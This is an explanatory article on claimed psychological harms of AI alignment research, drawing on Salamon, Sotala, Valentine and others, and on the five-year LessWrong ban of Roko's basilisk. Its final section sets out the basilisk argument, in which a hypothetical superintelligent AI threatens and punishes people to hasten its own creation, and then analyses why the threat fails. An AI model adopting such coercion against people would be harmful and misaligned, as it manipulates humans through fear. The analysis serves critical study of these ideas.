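# Psychological risks of AI alignment research and whether to restrict its discussion

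## Alignment research and the two harms ascribed to it

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend or value. It is part of AI safety, the wider field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, including through policy. Some people in the field say that thinking about alignment has made them anxious or hopeless, or has distorted their judgement. A few online communities and research groups have restricted discussion partly for that reason. These restrictions range from deleting posts to informally asking people to keep quiet. The most famous one banned discussion of a single argument on the forum LessWrong from 2010 to 2015.

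### What the work asks people to think about

Early work on alignment was known as Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a highly capable AI whose designers have made it benevolent. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined the goal by how a system behaves once it can make real-world plans. Its actions should benefit humans and not harm them, however far it advances. He thought an AI might quickly improve itself well past the human level, so a design could not depend on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false. The cautious assumption was that nobody could restrain it by force.

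The researcher has to predict how an agent much more capable than she is would pursue the goal she gives it, including by methods that would never occur to her.

Yudkowsky wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI that learns to make humans smile might end by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, leaving no room for people. He also considered less complete failures, like the robots in the story *With Folded Hands*, which keep humans safe and free of pain but disregard their liberty. Others considered outcomes worse than extinction. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker wanted to know how "worse-than-paperclipping" AIs are distributed around the Friendly ones in the space of possible designs, and expected to learn this only by doing the research. (The paperclipper is a stock example of an AI that turns everything,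 including people, into paperclips.) The worry is roughly that an AI whose goals involve people but are slightly wrong could treat them worse than one whose goals don't involve them at all.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out and aim for what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his running example, a man named Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants B. In a harder version, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but actually because he hates him. Fred would be horrified by the plan if the hatred faded, and Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of what Fred "really" wants. Applying the method to everyone means supposing that some practice considered normal today is a moral crime that people have yet to recognise. Yudkowsky's candidates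 included sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. A researcher who takes the exercise seriously has to be open to revising her convictions and her account of her own motives.

In a 2001 footnote, Yudkowsky wrote that a programmer doing this work who felt no anxiety at all would be far from perfect, and that even one with a string of reassuring results should keep a "professionally paranoid awareness of the risks". In 2004 he warned, "Beware lest Friendliness eat your soul." In the surrounding pages he complained that arguing over what an AI should want is "easy, fun, and distracting" while the technical problem goes unsolved. He seems to have had wasted effort in mind at least as much as suffering, so the warning is weak evidence that the work had psychologically harmed anyone.

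Much of today's alignment research feels quite different to the people doing it. In the dominant method, people compare a model's answers, and researchers turn the comparisons into a reward function and adjust the model until its answers score well. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They drew the sample from papers that cite four well-known works on language assistants and human feedback, which probably biases it towards the dominant method. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, analysed 172 articles and defined value alignment more broadly, as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that has to cope with the cognitive limits of both and the conflicting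 demands of different groups.

People with the same job title vary a great deal in their exposure to the disturbing questions. Someone who tunes reward functions may go months without thinking about extinction, while someone who studies near misses thinks about little else. This variation matters for any claim that the ideas cause the harm. Smart and colleagues also say that it is contested whether alignment with human values can avert catastrophe. They may be right, but even an unfounded fear can cause distress.

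### Who does it

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where much of the early discussion of alignment took place. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) came out of the same community and taught reasoning workshops, partly to prepare people to think about AI risk. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, became a main source of recruits.

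These small groups looked for commitment. One commenter on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, a 2009 invitation to an early fellowship, told applicants that strong motivation mattered most and that they did not need to agree with the institute's views. Another commenter, on *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a plan for recruiting researchers, asked whether "trustworthy" meant something like psychological stability. Two comments do not show who joined, but they raise the possibility that the field selected for a certain temperament from the start. A study of its members' mental health would have to allow for that.

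The field is now much larger and more ordinary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ alignment researchers, some of whom also do red-teaming, which means playing a hostile or troubled user to draw harmful output from a model. Universities also have alignment groups, as do non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR. Governments pay for some of the work, and Smart and colleagues mention a £15 million Alignment Project within the UK's AI Security Institute. Newcomers often start with a fellowship lasting a few months, such as MATS, which pairs them with established mentors, and then apply for the next grant or post.

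The preoccupations of this field are not typical of AI research as a whole. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, who were asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" It concludes that existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, was not the main worry for most of them. An open question picks up the worry that comes to mind first, so some respondents may fear existential risk without naming it. But alignment researchers are a minority within AI, and people who already took the danger seriously had more reason to join them.

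### Distress and distortion

People who speak of psychological harm from alignment work usually mean either distress or distortion. Distress is suffering such as anxiety, guilt, hopelessness or burnout, whether or not it amounts to a disorder. A researcher who reads a gloomy forecast, lies awake until three and dreads going back to work is in distress. Distortion is a lasting change for the worse in how someone judges evidence, values or their own duties. An example is an engineer who concludes that every hour with his children is stolen from future generations, and lives by this for years.

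Either harm can occur without the other. The engineer may feel great, and the sleepless researcher may have assessed the forecast well and may continue to do so with new evidence. But each harm can also contribute to the other, since long exhaustion impairs judgement and an impossible sense of duty wears people out.

Of the two harms, distortion is much harder to establish. People can report poor sleep, guilt and dread on a questionnaire, and their answers are some evidence. But they can hardly report whether their judgement has gone wrong, because they would have to use that same judgement to answer. An outside observer needs a standard of good judgement, and on this subject the standard is disputed. If someone leaves medicine for AI safety because an argument about extinction persuaded him, a colleague who finds the argument sound will think he responded to evidence, while one who finds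 it absurd may think his judgement has gone wrong.

### Information hazards

Those who favour restriction often borrow the term "information hazard" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as the risk created when true information spreads, or might spread, and could either do harm itself or help someone to do harm. A draft with the same title (Bostrom, 2009) already used the term a year before the LessWrong ban.

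Most of Bostrom's typology concerns enemies, markets and dangerous technology. Only the hazards to the knower's own mind bear on psychological harm. He does not sort these into distress and distortion, but most fit fairly clearly into one or the other.

| Bostrom's category | How the information harms the person who has it | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological reaction hazard | It causes sadness or some other reaction that lowers well-being | Distress |
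| Disappointment hazard | It is bad news | Distress |
| Spoiler hazard | It ruins fun that depended on suspense | Distress, usually mild |
| Embarrassment hazard | It exposes awkward facts about the person | Distress |
| Mindset hazard | It changes a basic attitude for the worse, for instance towards cynicism | Either |
| Belief-constituted value hazard | Knowing is itself a loss, as with innocence, however it feels | Neither exactly |
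| Ideological hazard | It combines with false or incomplete beliefs and sends the person in a bad direction | Distortion |
| Biasing hazard | It triggers or strengthens a bias | Distortion |
| Distraction and temptation hazards | It captures attention or weakens resolve | Either |
| Role model hazard | It acquaints the person with a bad example, which rubs off | Distortion |
| Neuropsychological hazard | It acts on peculiarities of the human brain that a more ideal mind would lack | Either |

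Ideological hazard probably matters most for alignment. In Bostrom's illustration, Bob believes that a scripture is literally true and means to obey it, but he doesn't know that it contains a command to drink sea water. Telling him about the command gives him true information, yet it makes him ill because of his existing false belief. An alignment researcher could be harmed in a similar way. The claim that a huge number of people might live in the future could be true and still ruin someone who already believes that any rest is a moral failure.

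Bostrom also describes an evocation hazard, in which the way information is presented causes harm. A vivid account of an event can trigger mental processes that a dry account does not. If this is how reading about AI catastrophe harms people, the subject could stay open to discussion, with writers describing it less vividly.

The typology has two limits here. Bostrom expressly declined to estimate how common or serious the harms he catalogued are, so the existence of a category is not evidence that alignment researchers suffer from it. He also excluded harm from false information, yet a false argument can frighten people as badly as a true one, and it is disputed whether the argument that LessWrong banned in 2010 was sound. Calling a false argument an information hazard on the grounds that somebody did make it, much as Bob's scripture does contain its command, would extend the label to every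 frightening falsehood and make Bostrom's restriction to truth meaningless. It seems better to keep the cases separate, since refutation is a remedy only for false arguments.

### Three separate questions

The psychological case for restricting discussion depends on whether alignment researchers suffer from distress or distortion, whether the ideas cause these harms, and whether restriction would reduce them.

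A research fellow on a four-month grant might sleep badly and feel hopeless. Her distress is real, but it could have several causes. The arguments about extinction that she reads all day could cause it, but so could her short grant or her sixty-hour weeks. She may also have been anxious at school, long before she heard of alignment, and the same conscientiousness that made her anxious may have drawn her to the field. Telling these causes apart would require comparing her with people on similar contracts in other subjects, and with colleagues who accept the same arguments but have secure jobs. Asking fellows how they feel cannot separate the causes, however many reply. The survey that Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, discussed with Luisa Rodriguez in June 2026 has this limit.

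Suppose the arguments are to blame after all, and the fellow's supervisor asks the group to stop discussing them. She already knows them, so she will keep thinking about them at night, without the colleagues who might have found a flaw in them. A newcomer who would otherwise have heard the arguments over lunch may never encounter them. Whether the request does more good than harm depends on how many people are in each position and on how silence affects those who already know the arguments. Her insomnia is not evidence about either. Bostrom noted that when the danger comes from partial information, as with some ideological hazards, the best response may be to provide more information.

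Restricting discussion can also help when the ideas themselves are harmless. If the fellow can't sleep because her housemates talk about work until midnight, a house rule against it might help.

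## How taking the stakes seriously can unsettle motives and judgement

*Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (Salamon, 2020) describes several ways that ideas about AI might lead to sleepless nights or bad decisions. Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and was partly describing side effects of its workshops. This makes her account more credible in one way, since she had reasons to keep quiet. But it also means that she mostly met people who were inclined to talk to someone at CFAR, so her observations may not apply more widely.

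She wrote that over twelve years she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take seriously Singularity scenarios, in which AI transforms or ends human life. She guessed that this change often disrupts people more than losing a childhood religion does. She didn't say how many of them had each problem, how long the problems lasted or how many had none.

### What people lost

Some people stopped believing that they were entitled to sleep, free time or spending money. One of them used to feel fine buying hot cocoa because the money had no important use, but now every cup seemed to need a fresh decision, or to prove that the buyer didn't care. Others took time off but couldn't enjoy it. In Salamon's example, a man goes to the beach with friends, beer and a guitar because it is on his to-do list, and he wonders why his friends keep making "meaningless mouth-noises" unrelated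 to what will happen to everyone.

People also became less curious. Those who had studied mathematics for its own sake, or history for fun, began to feel that only topics already labelled as relevant to AI risk deserved their time. Some lost interest in their PhD programme, their dance club or their partner's work. A day job they had learned from and somewhat enjoyed now felt like doing nothing while the world was at stake.

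Other people changed their minds about what was right or good. Some asked whether expedience now mattered more than honesty, and whether they could still expect others in the field to follow ordinary morality. Some reasoned that if happiness is valuable, they ought to hope for an AI that fills the universe with endless copies of one moment of a mouse's pleasure. They were puzzled that this didn't appeal to them. Others decided that because AI risk is so important, they should pick someone at MIRI or a similar organisation, more or less at random, and assume that person knew better than they did what to do with their careers.

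These cases include both distress and distorted thinking. The man at the beach is unhappy, while the person who has handed over his career decisions may feel relieved.

### When the old reasons no longer seem to apply

Salamon explained much of this by comparing it with religion. Most believers and most atheists think it is worth getting out of bed in the morning and okay to care about one's friends. But people who have just lost their faith often become unsure of both for a while, because their reasons depended on God. They have to find other reasons, which is harder because some things really are different if God doesn't exist, and they can't tell in advance which of their beliefs should survive.

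The same thing can happen to someone who becomes convinced about AI. Take Helen, an invented programmer, who might reason as follows:

1. Advanced AI could kill everyone.
2. Her work could make that very slightly less likely.
3. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of so large a loss is worth more than an evening off.
4. So she should work this evening.
5. The same is true of every evening, so she may not rest.

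People dispute the first three steps, but the argument fails at step 5 even if all three are correct. Steps 3 and 4 concern a single evening, with the rest of Helen's life held fixed, and giving up one evening may well be worth it. But the value of working one evening depends on how many others she has given up. Suppose Helen gets 50 useful hours out of a normal week. In her first week without rest, she works 70 hours and gets 65 useful ones. By the third month, she is tired enough to make mistakes that colleagues have to fix, and her 70 hours yield only 40 useful ones. If the stakes were a thousand times higher, the 50 hours and the 40 hours would both be worth a thousand times more, so resting would still be better.

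The man at the beach shows that this repair is incomplete. He already accepts that rest will make him more effective, which is why the beach is on his list, but he can't enjoy it because he still thinks he has to justify rest in terms of AI. The more basic mistake may be Helen's unwritten assumption that she is allowed an evening off only if it is the best use of the evening. On many moral views, that assumption is false. Some strict utilitarians accept it and would say that Helen is right to feel guilty about any rest beyond what her work requires. Whether her judgement has gone wrong therefore depends partly on a disputed question in ethics, and partly on whether she has noticed that she took a side on it.

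A person can also accept the strict view and find that he can't live by it. A commenter on the post, moridinamael, saw three ways of coping when what someone calculates he should do differs from what motivates him. He can force himself, slowly train himself to find different things meaningful, or give up and live with a low level of guilt. The commenter had tried force, collapsed into giving up, and eventually found people they got along with and settled into the slow retraining.

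Taking the stakes seriously can lead people to give up honesty, just as it can lead them to give up rest. Suppose Helen tests an alignment method and it works six times out of ten. A grant committee will fund the project if she mentions only the six successes, and she thinks the project might help save the world, which makes a small omission seem trivial. But the committee is choosing between projects, and another group may build on her result. If the outcome matters enormously, so does giving these people accurate information. The omission would be trivial if honesty were just something pleasant to have around, what Salamon called a "local consumption good". On Salamon's view, many of the reasons for honesty get stronger as the stakes rise. However, the reasons many people learned as children don't obviously apply to the end of the world, so they have to think the matter through again, often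 when they are already upset.

The step from "this is very important" to "somebody else should decide for me" is weaker still. The importance of AI risk makes a bad decision about Helen's career more harmful, but it isn't evidence about who would make a better one.

### The prospect of death

Some of the suffering can arise without any mistake in reasoning. Salamon thought part of the disorientation perhaps came from "emotional reeling" at the possibility of death, including the death of one's culture, species and way of life. She gave this only a sentence, but she also reported that many people who told her AI risk was merely abstract to them burst into tears or showed other strong emotion when asked certain questions.

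Michael Soareverix described something like this in an online comment addressed to anyone in the same position. He had spent nearly a year burned out, crying at night as he imagined superintelligent machines tearing away everyone he loved. He mentioned no guilt about cocoa or doubts about honesty, but he did say he has a naturally low threshold for fear and existential dread, so even this fairly pure case of fear may have a second cause. He offered his readers a different way of seeing their mortality. He wrote that everyone who has ever lived has died, and their lives still had meaning.

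It can be hard to distinguish the losses a forecast predicts from the things people give up because they believe it. *Mourning a life without AI* is by a writer whose newsletter had the subtitle "I won't get to raise a family because of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most things people can). One reader replied that "won't get to" should be "don't want to". The reader thought it more than 90% likely that the writer could raise children to adulthood in a relatively normal way if he tried, and pointed out that parents have always raised children for a world unlike their own. The reader seems right about the wording, since the writer was making a choice. Whether it was a bad choice depends on the forecast, and the reader's 90% estimate is also an opinion.

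### Training that weakens people's defences

Salamon's remaining explanation is that the teaching was partly to blame. She distinguished two kinds of "puzzle", by which she meant any situation that gets a person to try things and adjust to the results, consciously or not. A reality-revealing puzzle leaves the person in better contact with the world, as when a child whittling a stick learns about bark, woodchips and her own hands. A reality-masking puzzle rewards the person for keeping some part of the world out of sight.

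Her example of masking came from her work as a maths tutor. Some months into the job, she realised that she had been unconsciously learning to cue her students to act as if her words made sense. She got a small reward each time a student stopped looking confused, whether the student had understood the algebra or had only picked up that it was time to nod. So she got better at getting students to nod and worse at seeing what they had learned, though she hadn't set out to deceive them or herself.

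Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, doubted that the puzzle was the cause. He had also tutored maths, unpaid and because his mother told him to, but he mostly had fun drawing diagrams and asking the students what they understood, and he noticed no such effect. Salamon agreed that what counts as a puzzle depends on the person. In later comments she tried to restate the distinction in terms of which process is learning to manipulate which. In this version, the child is learning to manage the wood, while some part of the tutor is learning to manage what the tutor sees. She said she still wasn't satisfied with it.

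People arrive at a workshop with habits that protect them from nonsense and rash action, which Salamon called an "epistemic immune system". One such habit is dismissing whatever sounds absurd. It gets in the way of thinking about AI risk, so a teacher who helps someone drop it seems to have succeeded. Months later, the same person hears another absurd-sounding claim, this one false, and no longer has the habit that would have led him to reject it, and the teacher probably isn't there to notice.

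She listed several defences that the community's teaching tends to weaken. The Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, make some effort to weaken three of them: dismissing absurd claims, saying "I don't know" when one lacks respectable evidence, and keeping beliefs in separate compartments. CFAR workshops sometimes weakened people's instinctive distaste for certain groups and ideas, and could also weaken the tendency to act from a social role. A class called Goal Factoring used to teach participants to name the outcome they wanted from studying instead of saying "I'm studying for my exam because I'm a college student". The exercise is clearly useful, but a student who studies only for the sake of a career in 2040 can quickly lose her reason to study if her forecast of the next twenty years changes. Studying because she is a student doesn't depend on that forecast.

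Another defence on the list keeps one goal from displacing all the others. Participants would arrive saying they knew some hobby wasn't rational but they liked it anyway. The workshops explicitly warned against treating feelings as irrational, but they also encouraged people to make their goals more consistent. Some people responded by suddenly treating nearly everything they cared about as a means to a single purpose. Someone who does this has already accepted the assumption behind Helen's argument.

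Salamon thought these changes had benefits as well as drawbacks, and she wanted a form of training that would do less damage. A commenter called Jiro doubted that anyone could weaken the defences selectively. Everyone thinks their own beliefs are accurate, so a rule that lets people switch off a defence when it blocks an accurate belief lets them switch it off whenever they like. Jiro compared it to letting the police search a house without a warrant as long as the owner is guilty. The objection is good against a person working alone, who can rely only on her own judgement of when a defence is blocking an accurate belief, but it is weaker where other people can check the conclusion.

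Salamon herself raised a related difficulty. Someone's explicit reasoning may start to reach very weird conclusions, and unease may stop him from following it. Helping him past the unease lets him see where the reasoning leads, but it also hides whatever the unease was responding to. This help is both revealing and masking by her definition, and she had no general way of deciding such cases.

Bias may also affect what people believe about AI. A commenter called interstice argued that independent researchers, who want their work to matter, have a motive to think the mainstream AI field is too incompetent to deal with the danger on its own. People inside established institutions have the opposite motive. If so, the independent researchers' ideas may have become more alarming than the evidence warrants, and newcomers who absorb them will naturally feel that everything else they do is pointless.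 Even if this explains where the beliefs come from, it doesn't show that they are false.

The most serious event in Salamon's account happened in CFAR's first year or so of running workshops, when a participant became manic a couple of weeks after attending one. Salamon thought it plausible that the workshop was part of the trigger. CFAR then learned the warning signs and took steps that, in her view, mostly succeeded in making such episodes less likely. She also asked around and heard of similar episodes after meditation retreats, philosophy courses, recreational drug use, unrelated self-help workshops and leaving home for college. She guessed that taking ideas seriously was not the main cause. The case is therefore poor evidence that thinking about AI can cause mania, though it is some evidence that a few intense days of self-examination can.

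### Keeping the subject abstract, or avoiding it

Salamon expected that some people would be helped by reasoning about AI catastrophe as they might about a chess position, without picturing it, but she thought this precaution insufficient for two reasons. First, the topic affects people more than they intend or realise, and some who called it abstract then wept. Second, vivid understanding often helps research. Mathematicians try to see why a theorem is true as well as following the proof line by line, and the physicist Richard Feynman worked to picture what he was studying. She guessed that alignment researchers similarly do better work when they have a concrete feel for the problem.

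The second reason is weaker than it looks. Feynman's example supports the claim that a researcher needs to vividly picture how a training process might produce an AI with the wrong goal, but it is less clear that she needs to vividly picture her family dying. If people can do the first without the second, detachment might protect them without much harm to their work, but Salamon's first reason suggests that many of them can't.

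Many people told Salamon over the years that they were choosing not to think much about these scenarios in case it destabilised them, and she suspected that this fear keeps many people capable of useful technical work on alignment away from the topic. Many also told her that something they learned at CFAR had made them confident enough to try, though at least one later reported that this confidence had been a mistake. Most of the people who feared harm didn't test that fear, so their reports don't show that the harm would have happened. If they were wrong, the field has lost potential contributors unnecessarily, but some may know their own history well enough to be right.

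### Prior guilt, conversion and recovery

Kaj Sotala, another writer on LessWrong, recognised most of the disruptions in himself and traced them to long-standing feelings of moral obligation, guilt and worthlessness. More than once, a friend had become depressed and suicidal and clung to him for help, and he had wondered, as he did about AI, what right he had to rest when somebody else was so much worse off. Rejecting the more extreme forms of consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action matter, was part of his recovery, but the problems cleared up more thoroughly only once he found ways to deal with the underlying feelings.

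He also suggested that such people are drawn to the community. The Sequences can look like a set of mathematically correct rules for thinking and acting, and someone who feels worthless may hope that following them hard enough will make the feeling stop. It won't, because consequentialism always requires more than a human being can do, so they can never do enough. If Sotala is right, alignment research would contain many guilt-ridden people even if its ideas harmed nobody. In his own case, however, the ideas gave him more evidence for an existing belief that he was worthless, and removed some of his defences against it.

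His story is better evidence than most testimony because he had the same thoughts in a situation that had nothing to do with AI, which allows a comparison. Rose Hadshar's first episode is similar. Her partner argued her into effective altruism, and she felt that she had to either say she didn't care about more children dying of malaria or admit defeat. She admitted defeat, took a job she really didn't like and spent much of her free time on community building that didn't excite her. Reading D. H. Lawrence's *Women in Love* got her out of it by making her feel that life was too short to be miserable. These two accounts suggest that the idea of an unlimited duty to help may be what causes the harm, and that AI is one of several things that can trigger it.

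Hadshar had a second episode after she had begun working on the long-term future, when she deliberately tried to take herself and her work more seriously. She knew this was risky and thought that knowing would protect her, but she became stressed and exhausted. She then stopped and went back to treating her job as a nine-to-five.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted most of Salamon's description but thought her comparison might be the wrong way round. He wrote that deciding you can't justify buying cocoa would be odd for someone who had lost his faith in God, but much less odd for someone who had just found God. He thought people who come to believe in AI risk acquire an overwhelming new concern that makes everything else look worth sacrificing. He stressed that he was comparing the experience and did not think AI risk was a religion. Pace replied that discovering that nobody competent is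 looking after civilisation does feel like losing a faith.

The two comparisons point to different remedies. Someone who has lost his reasons for being honest or seeing his friends needs new ones, while someone who still has those reasons but feels that a bigger concern outranks them needs to limit that concern. Most of the thoughts Salamon reported (the cocoa, the wasted day job, the pointless history books) seem to fit the second case. Her question about why one should get out of bed seems to fit the first, but it comes from her description of new atheists, and as Mowshowitz noted, converts seldom ask it.

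Pace went through many of these disruptions at university. For about six months, whenever he met someone, he began by listing ten or fifteen possible topics and trying to work out which would be most useful. Many people found this so taxing that they stopped wanting to see him. He avoided people who didn't care about existential risk and couldn't talk to his mother about politics. At his twentieth birthday party he gave ten friends a half-hour slide presentation of his life plan. Looking back, he called these "transitional problems" and said the overall effect on his competence, friendships and happiness had been strongly positive. He became easier to be around once he trusted his own thinking and realised he could find work he cared about without good grades.

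We have no reason to doubt him, but we can't infer from his story how common recovery is. He stayed in the community and found a job there, while people who left in a bad state were less likely to be reading LessWrong in 2020. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a post about disorientation attracts comments from people who have been disoriented.

The lack of a comparison group matters most for claims about cause. Pace's difficulties came at an age when many students drop old friends, argue with their parents and panic about their careers. To measure how much the ideas contributed, a researcher would have to compare him with students who took up an equally consuming cause, such as climate activism, and students who read the same arguments about AI but were unmoved. If the climate activists also stopped being able to enjoy the beach, that would suggest the sense of duty was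 responsible. If the AI group did much worse than the activists, even after accounting for earlier anxiety or guilt, that would suggest something about AI was responsible. Salamon's conversations aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but they do establish that some people have these thoughts, and they record them in enough detail to show which inferences are bad.

### Fear as an addiction

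Valentine, another co-founder of CFAR, left in 2018 and later decided that he had been using fear of the end of the world like a drug. In a 2022 essay, *Here's the exit*, he argued that many people on LessWrong were doing the same. In his account, these people have some old pain that they find unbearable. Thinking hard about AI catastrophe distracts them from it and keeps their bodies in a state of alarm, which is sometimes thrilling and sometimes ends in collapse. Because the thinking never addresses the pain, they have to keep doing it. Valentine's advice was to notice the thoughts, pause and pay attention to bodily sensations for a few seconds at a time, until the underlying fear became bearable. He said he wasn't denying that AI was dangerous.

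His main evidence was that the alarm didn't match the danger. He argued that if your body is preparing for an emergency but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not perceiving reality accurately. One critic imagined being locked in a room, days away from dying of thirst, with a combination lock to work through, which is a real emergency that lasts for days. Another reader answered that a pounding heart wouldn't help with the lock either. That is fair, but an unhelpful reaction can still be a response to the danger itself rather than to an old emotional wound.

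Some readers said the essay described them well, and one wished they had read it in 2018, when they were "spiraling really badly". Others said it didn't describe them at all and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Those denials refute the universal form of the claim, unless the deniers are deceiving themselves. Valentine came close to saying they are when he wrote that the need for an answer about the real AI problem itself comes from the addiction. A theory that counts disagreement as a symptom is very hard to test. Several critics also disliked the demand that people get "sober" before doing useful work, since most good work in history was probably done by people who were still afraid. These objections don't refute the narrower claim that old pain drives some people's terror about AI, which is close to what Sotala said about himself.

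In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in 2025, Valentine proposed something closer to a test. He suggested that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did when he was writing. One reader objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. The proposal is also a weak test of his psychological claim. An uneventful 2028 would be some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, but it wouldn't show whether the people who made them were afraid for reasons of their own, since such people could have made a good forecast and calm people a bad one.

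## Roko's basilisk: a frightening argument and a five-year ban

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko published an argument that gave people like Helen, the programmer who thought she could never take an evening off, something worse than guilt to fear. He suggested that a benevolent superintelligent AI, if anyone built one, might punish those who had known what was at stake and held back. Readers came to call this Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument would supposedly put a person in danger.

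### The argument

Roko's target was Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that aims at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. With its unstated steps filled in, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone may one day build a superintelligent AI with this aim.
2. The AI would prefer to have come into existence sooner and more certainly, because it could prevent a great many deaths, and because humanity might otherwise die out first.
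3. People living before then can make this more likely with money or work, and more of them would do so if they expected punishment for refusing.
4. Some of them can predict what the AI would do, so its future policy can influence them now, even though it can't send them a message.
5. The AI would therefore adopt a policy of punishing people who knew about the danger and didn't do all they could.
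6. Helen knows about the danger and still buys cocoa, so she should expect punishment unless she changes her ways.

Roko wrote about donors who knew about existential risks but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. He thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, since they could best imagine its reasoning in detail. He admitted that this would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian". According to the history of the episode on the Alignment Forum, a technical discussion site run by the same non-profit as LessWrong, he concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way. Many retellings omit that conclusion and present the argument as a reason to help build such an AI.

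If the AI arrives after Helen's death, the argument needs another premise. Popular versions have the AI torture a simulated copy of her, which threatens Helen only if she has reason to fear the copy's torture as she would her own. Philosophers disagree about whether she does. Someone who thinks the copy would be another person might pity it but needn't fear for herself.

Roko based step 4 on a real dispute in decision theory, though it can sound like the claim that the future causes the past. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Under causal decision theory, an act is judged by what it causes, so both players should defect, which leaves them with $1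 each.

Now suppose a player faces an exact copy of herself. The copy will choose whatever she chooses, so either both get $10 or both get $1. Cooperating looks better, though her choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Yudkowsky devised timeless decision theory partly to get this case right. The cryptographer Wei Dai later developed updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the best general policy instead of the best single act.

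Roko extended this reasoning across time. In the Alignment Forum's version of his example, Alice lives before Bob, who is a computer program. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a lot of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain he will exist, so she has a reason to pay him now. If Bob followed causal decision theory, she could see from the code that he wouldn't punish her, because punishment couldn't change whether she had paid. But if he followed timeless decision theory, he might treat his policy and her prediction of it as linked, like the choices of the two copies, and carry out the threat.

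### Why it frightened some readers

Unlike most alarming forecasts, which are about everyone, Roko's basilisk threatens only people who understand the argument. Someone frightened by an idea can normally calm herself by examining it more carefully, but examining this one requires her to imagine the AI's reasoning, which seems to be what exposes her to the threat. She may also hesitate to ask a friend where the mistake is, since explaining the argument would seem to put the friend in danger too.

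The argument also resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that a person should try to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because hell would be infinitely worse than anything a believer might give up. Similarly, a reader who thinks the AI's threat is very unlikely may still be frightened if the punishment is bad enough.

Nobody meets Roko's standard of giving away all disposable income. People like Kaj Sotala, who felt worthless and guilty long before they thought about AI, may easily believe that they would deserve the AI's punishment. This is a guess about who would be most vulnerable, because nobody has systematically studied readers' reactions.

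### Why the threat does not pay

An AI has reason to adopt a policy of punishment only if it gains more from the extra help than it loses by punishing. Suppose that Helen's help would be worth 100 units of whatever the AI values, and that the AI would lose 10 units by punishing her. Without a threat, there is a 20% chance that she helps. If the threat raises this to 70%, the AI gains 50 units on average. There is a 30% chance that it has to punish her, which is an average loss of 3 units, so its average net gain is 47 units.

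But suppose Helen ignores all such threats. Her chance of helping stays at 20%, so the AI gains nothing by threatening her. It also has an 80% chance of having to punish her, so it loses 8 units on average. It would lose even more by threatening someone who resents threats and helps less because of them.

| How the person responds | Chance of helping without the threat | Chance with it | Value of the extra help | Expected cost of punishing | Net result for the AI |
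|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often gives in | 20% | 70% | +50 | 3 | +47 |
| Ignores threats | 20% | 20% | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Resents threats | 20% | 10% | −10 | 9 | −19 |

In symbols, the threat pays only if

(p₁ − p₀) × G > (1 − p₁) × C

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances that she helps without and with the threat, G is the value of her help and C is the cost of punishing her. If she ignores the threat, p₁ equals p₀ and the left side is zero, however large G is. The vast value of a good future makes the argument frightening, but it makes no difference to the AI's dealings with someone who won't respond. An AI that understood Helen would know this about her and leave her alone.

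This is less reassuring for someone who wavers. With the figures above, the threat becomes worthwhile for the AI once it raises her chance of helping from 20% to about 27%, so she has some leeway. But if the AI gained a million times as much from her help as it lost by punishing her, a rise of less than one in a million would be enough, and few people could be sure that a threat would affect them less than that.

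Another difficulty is that an AI that has to make a single threat to everybody could benefit overall even if it gains nothing from Helen. Of 100 readers, the threat might persuade 50 who otherwise wouldn't have helped, while the AI would have to punish 30 who still refuse, including Helen. However, the argument already assumes that the AI knows individual people in great detail, so it could tell which people would never have given in and not punish them.

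Most LessWrong readers who objected at the time argued more simply that once the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, so punishing them uses up resources and changes nothing. This objection is decisive under causal decision theory but, as Yudkowsky acknowledged on Reddit in 2014, not under the theories Roko was using. If two agents can rationally cooperate because their choices are linked, a later agent might rationally carry out a threat for the same reason.

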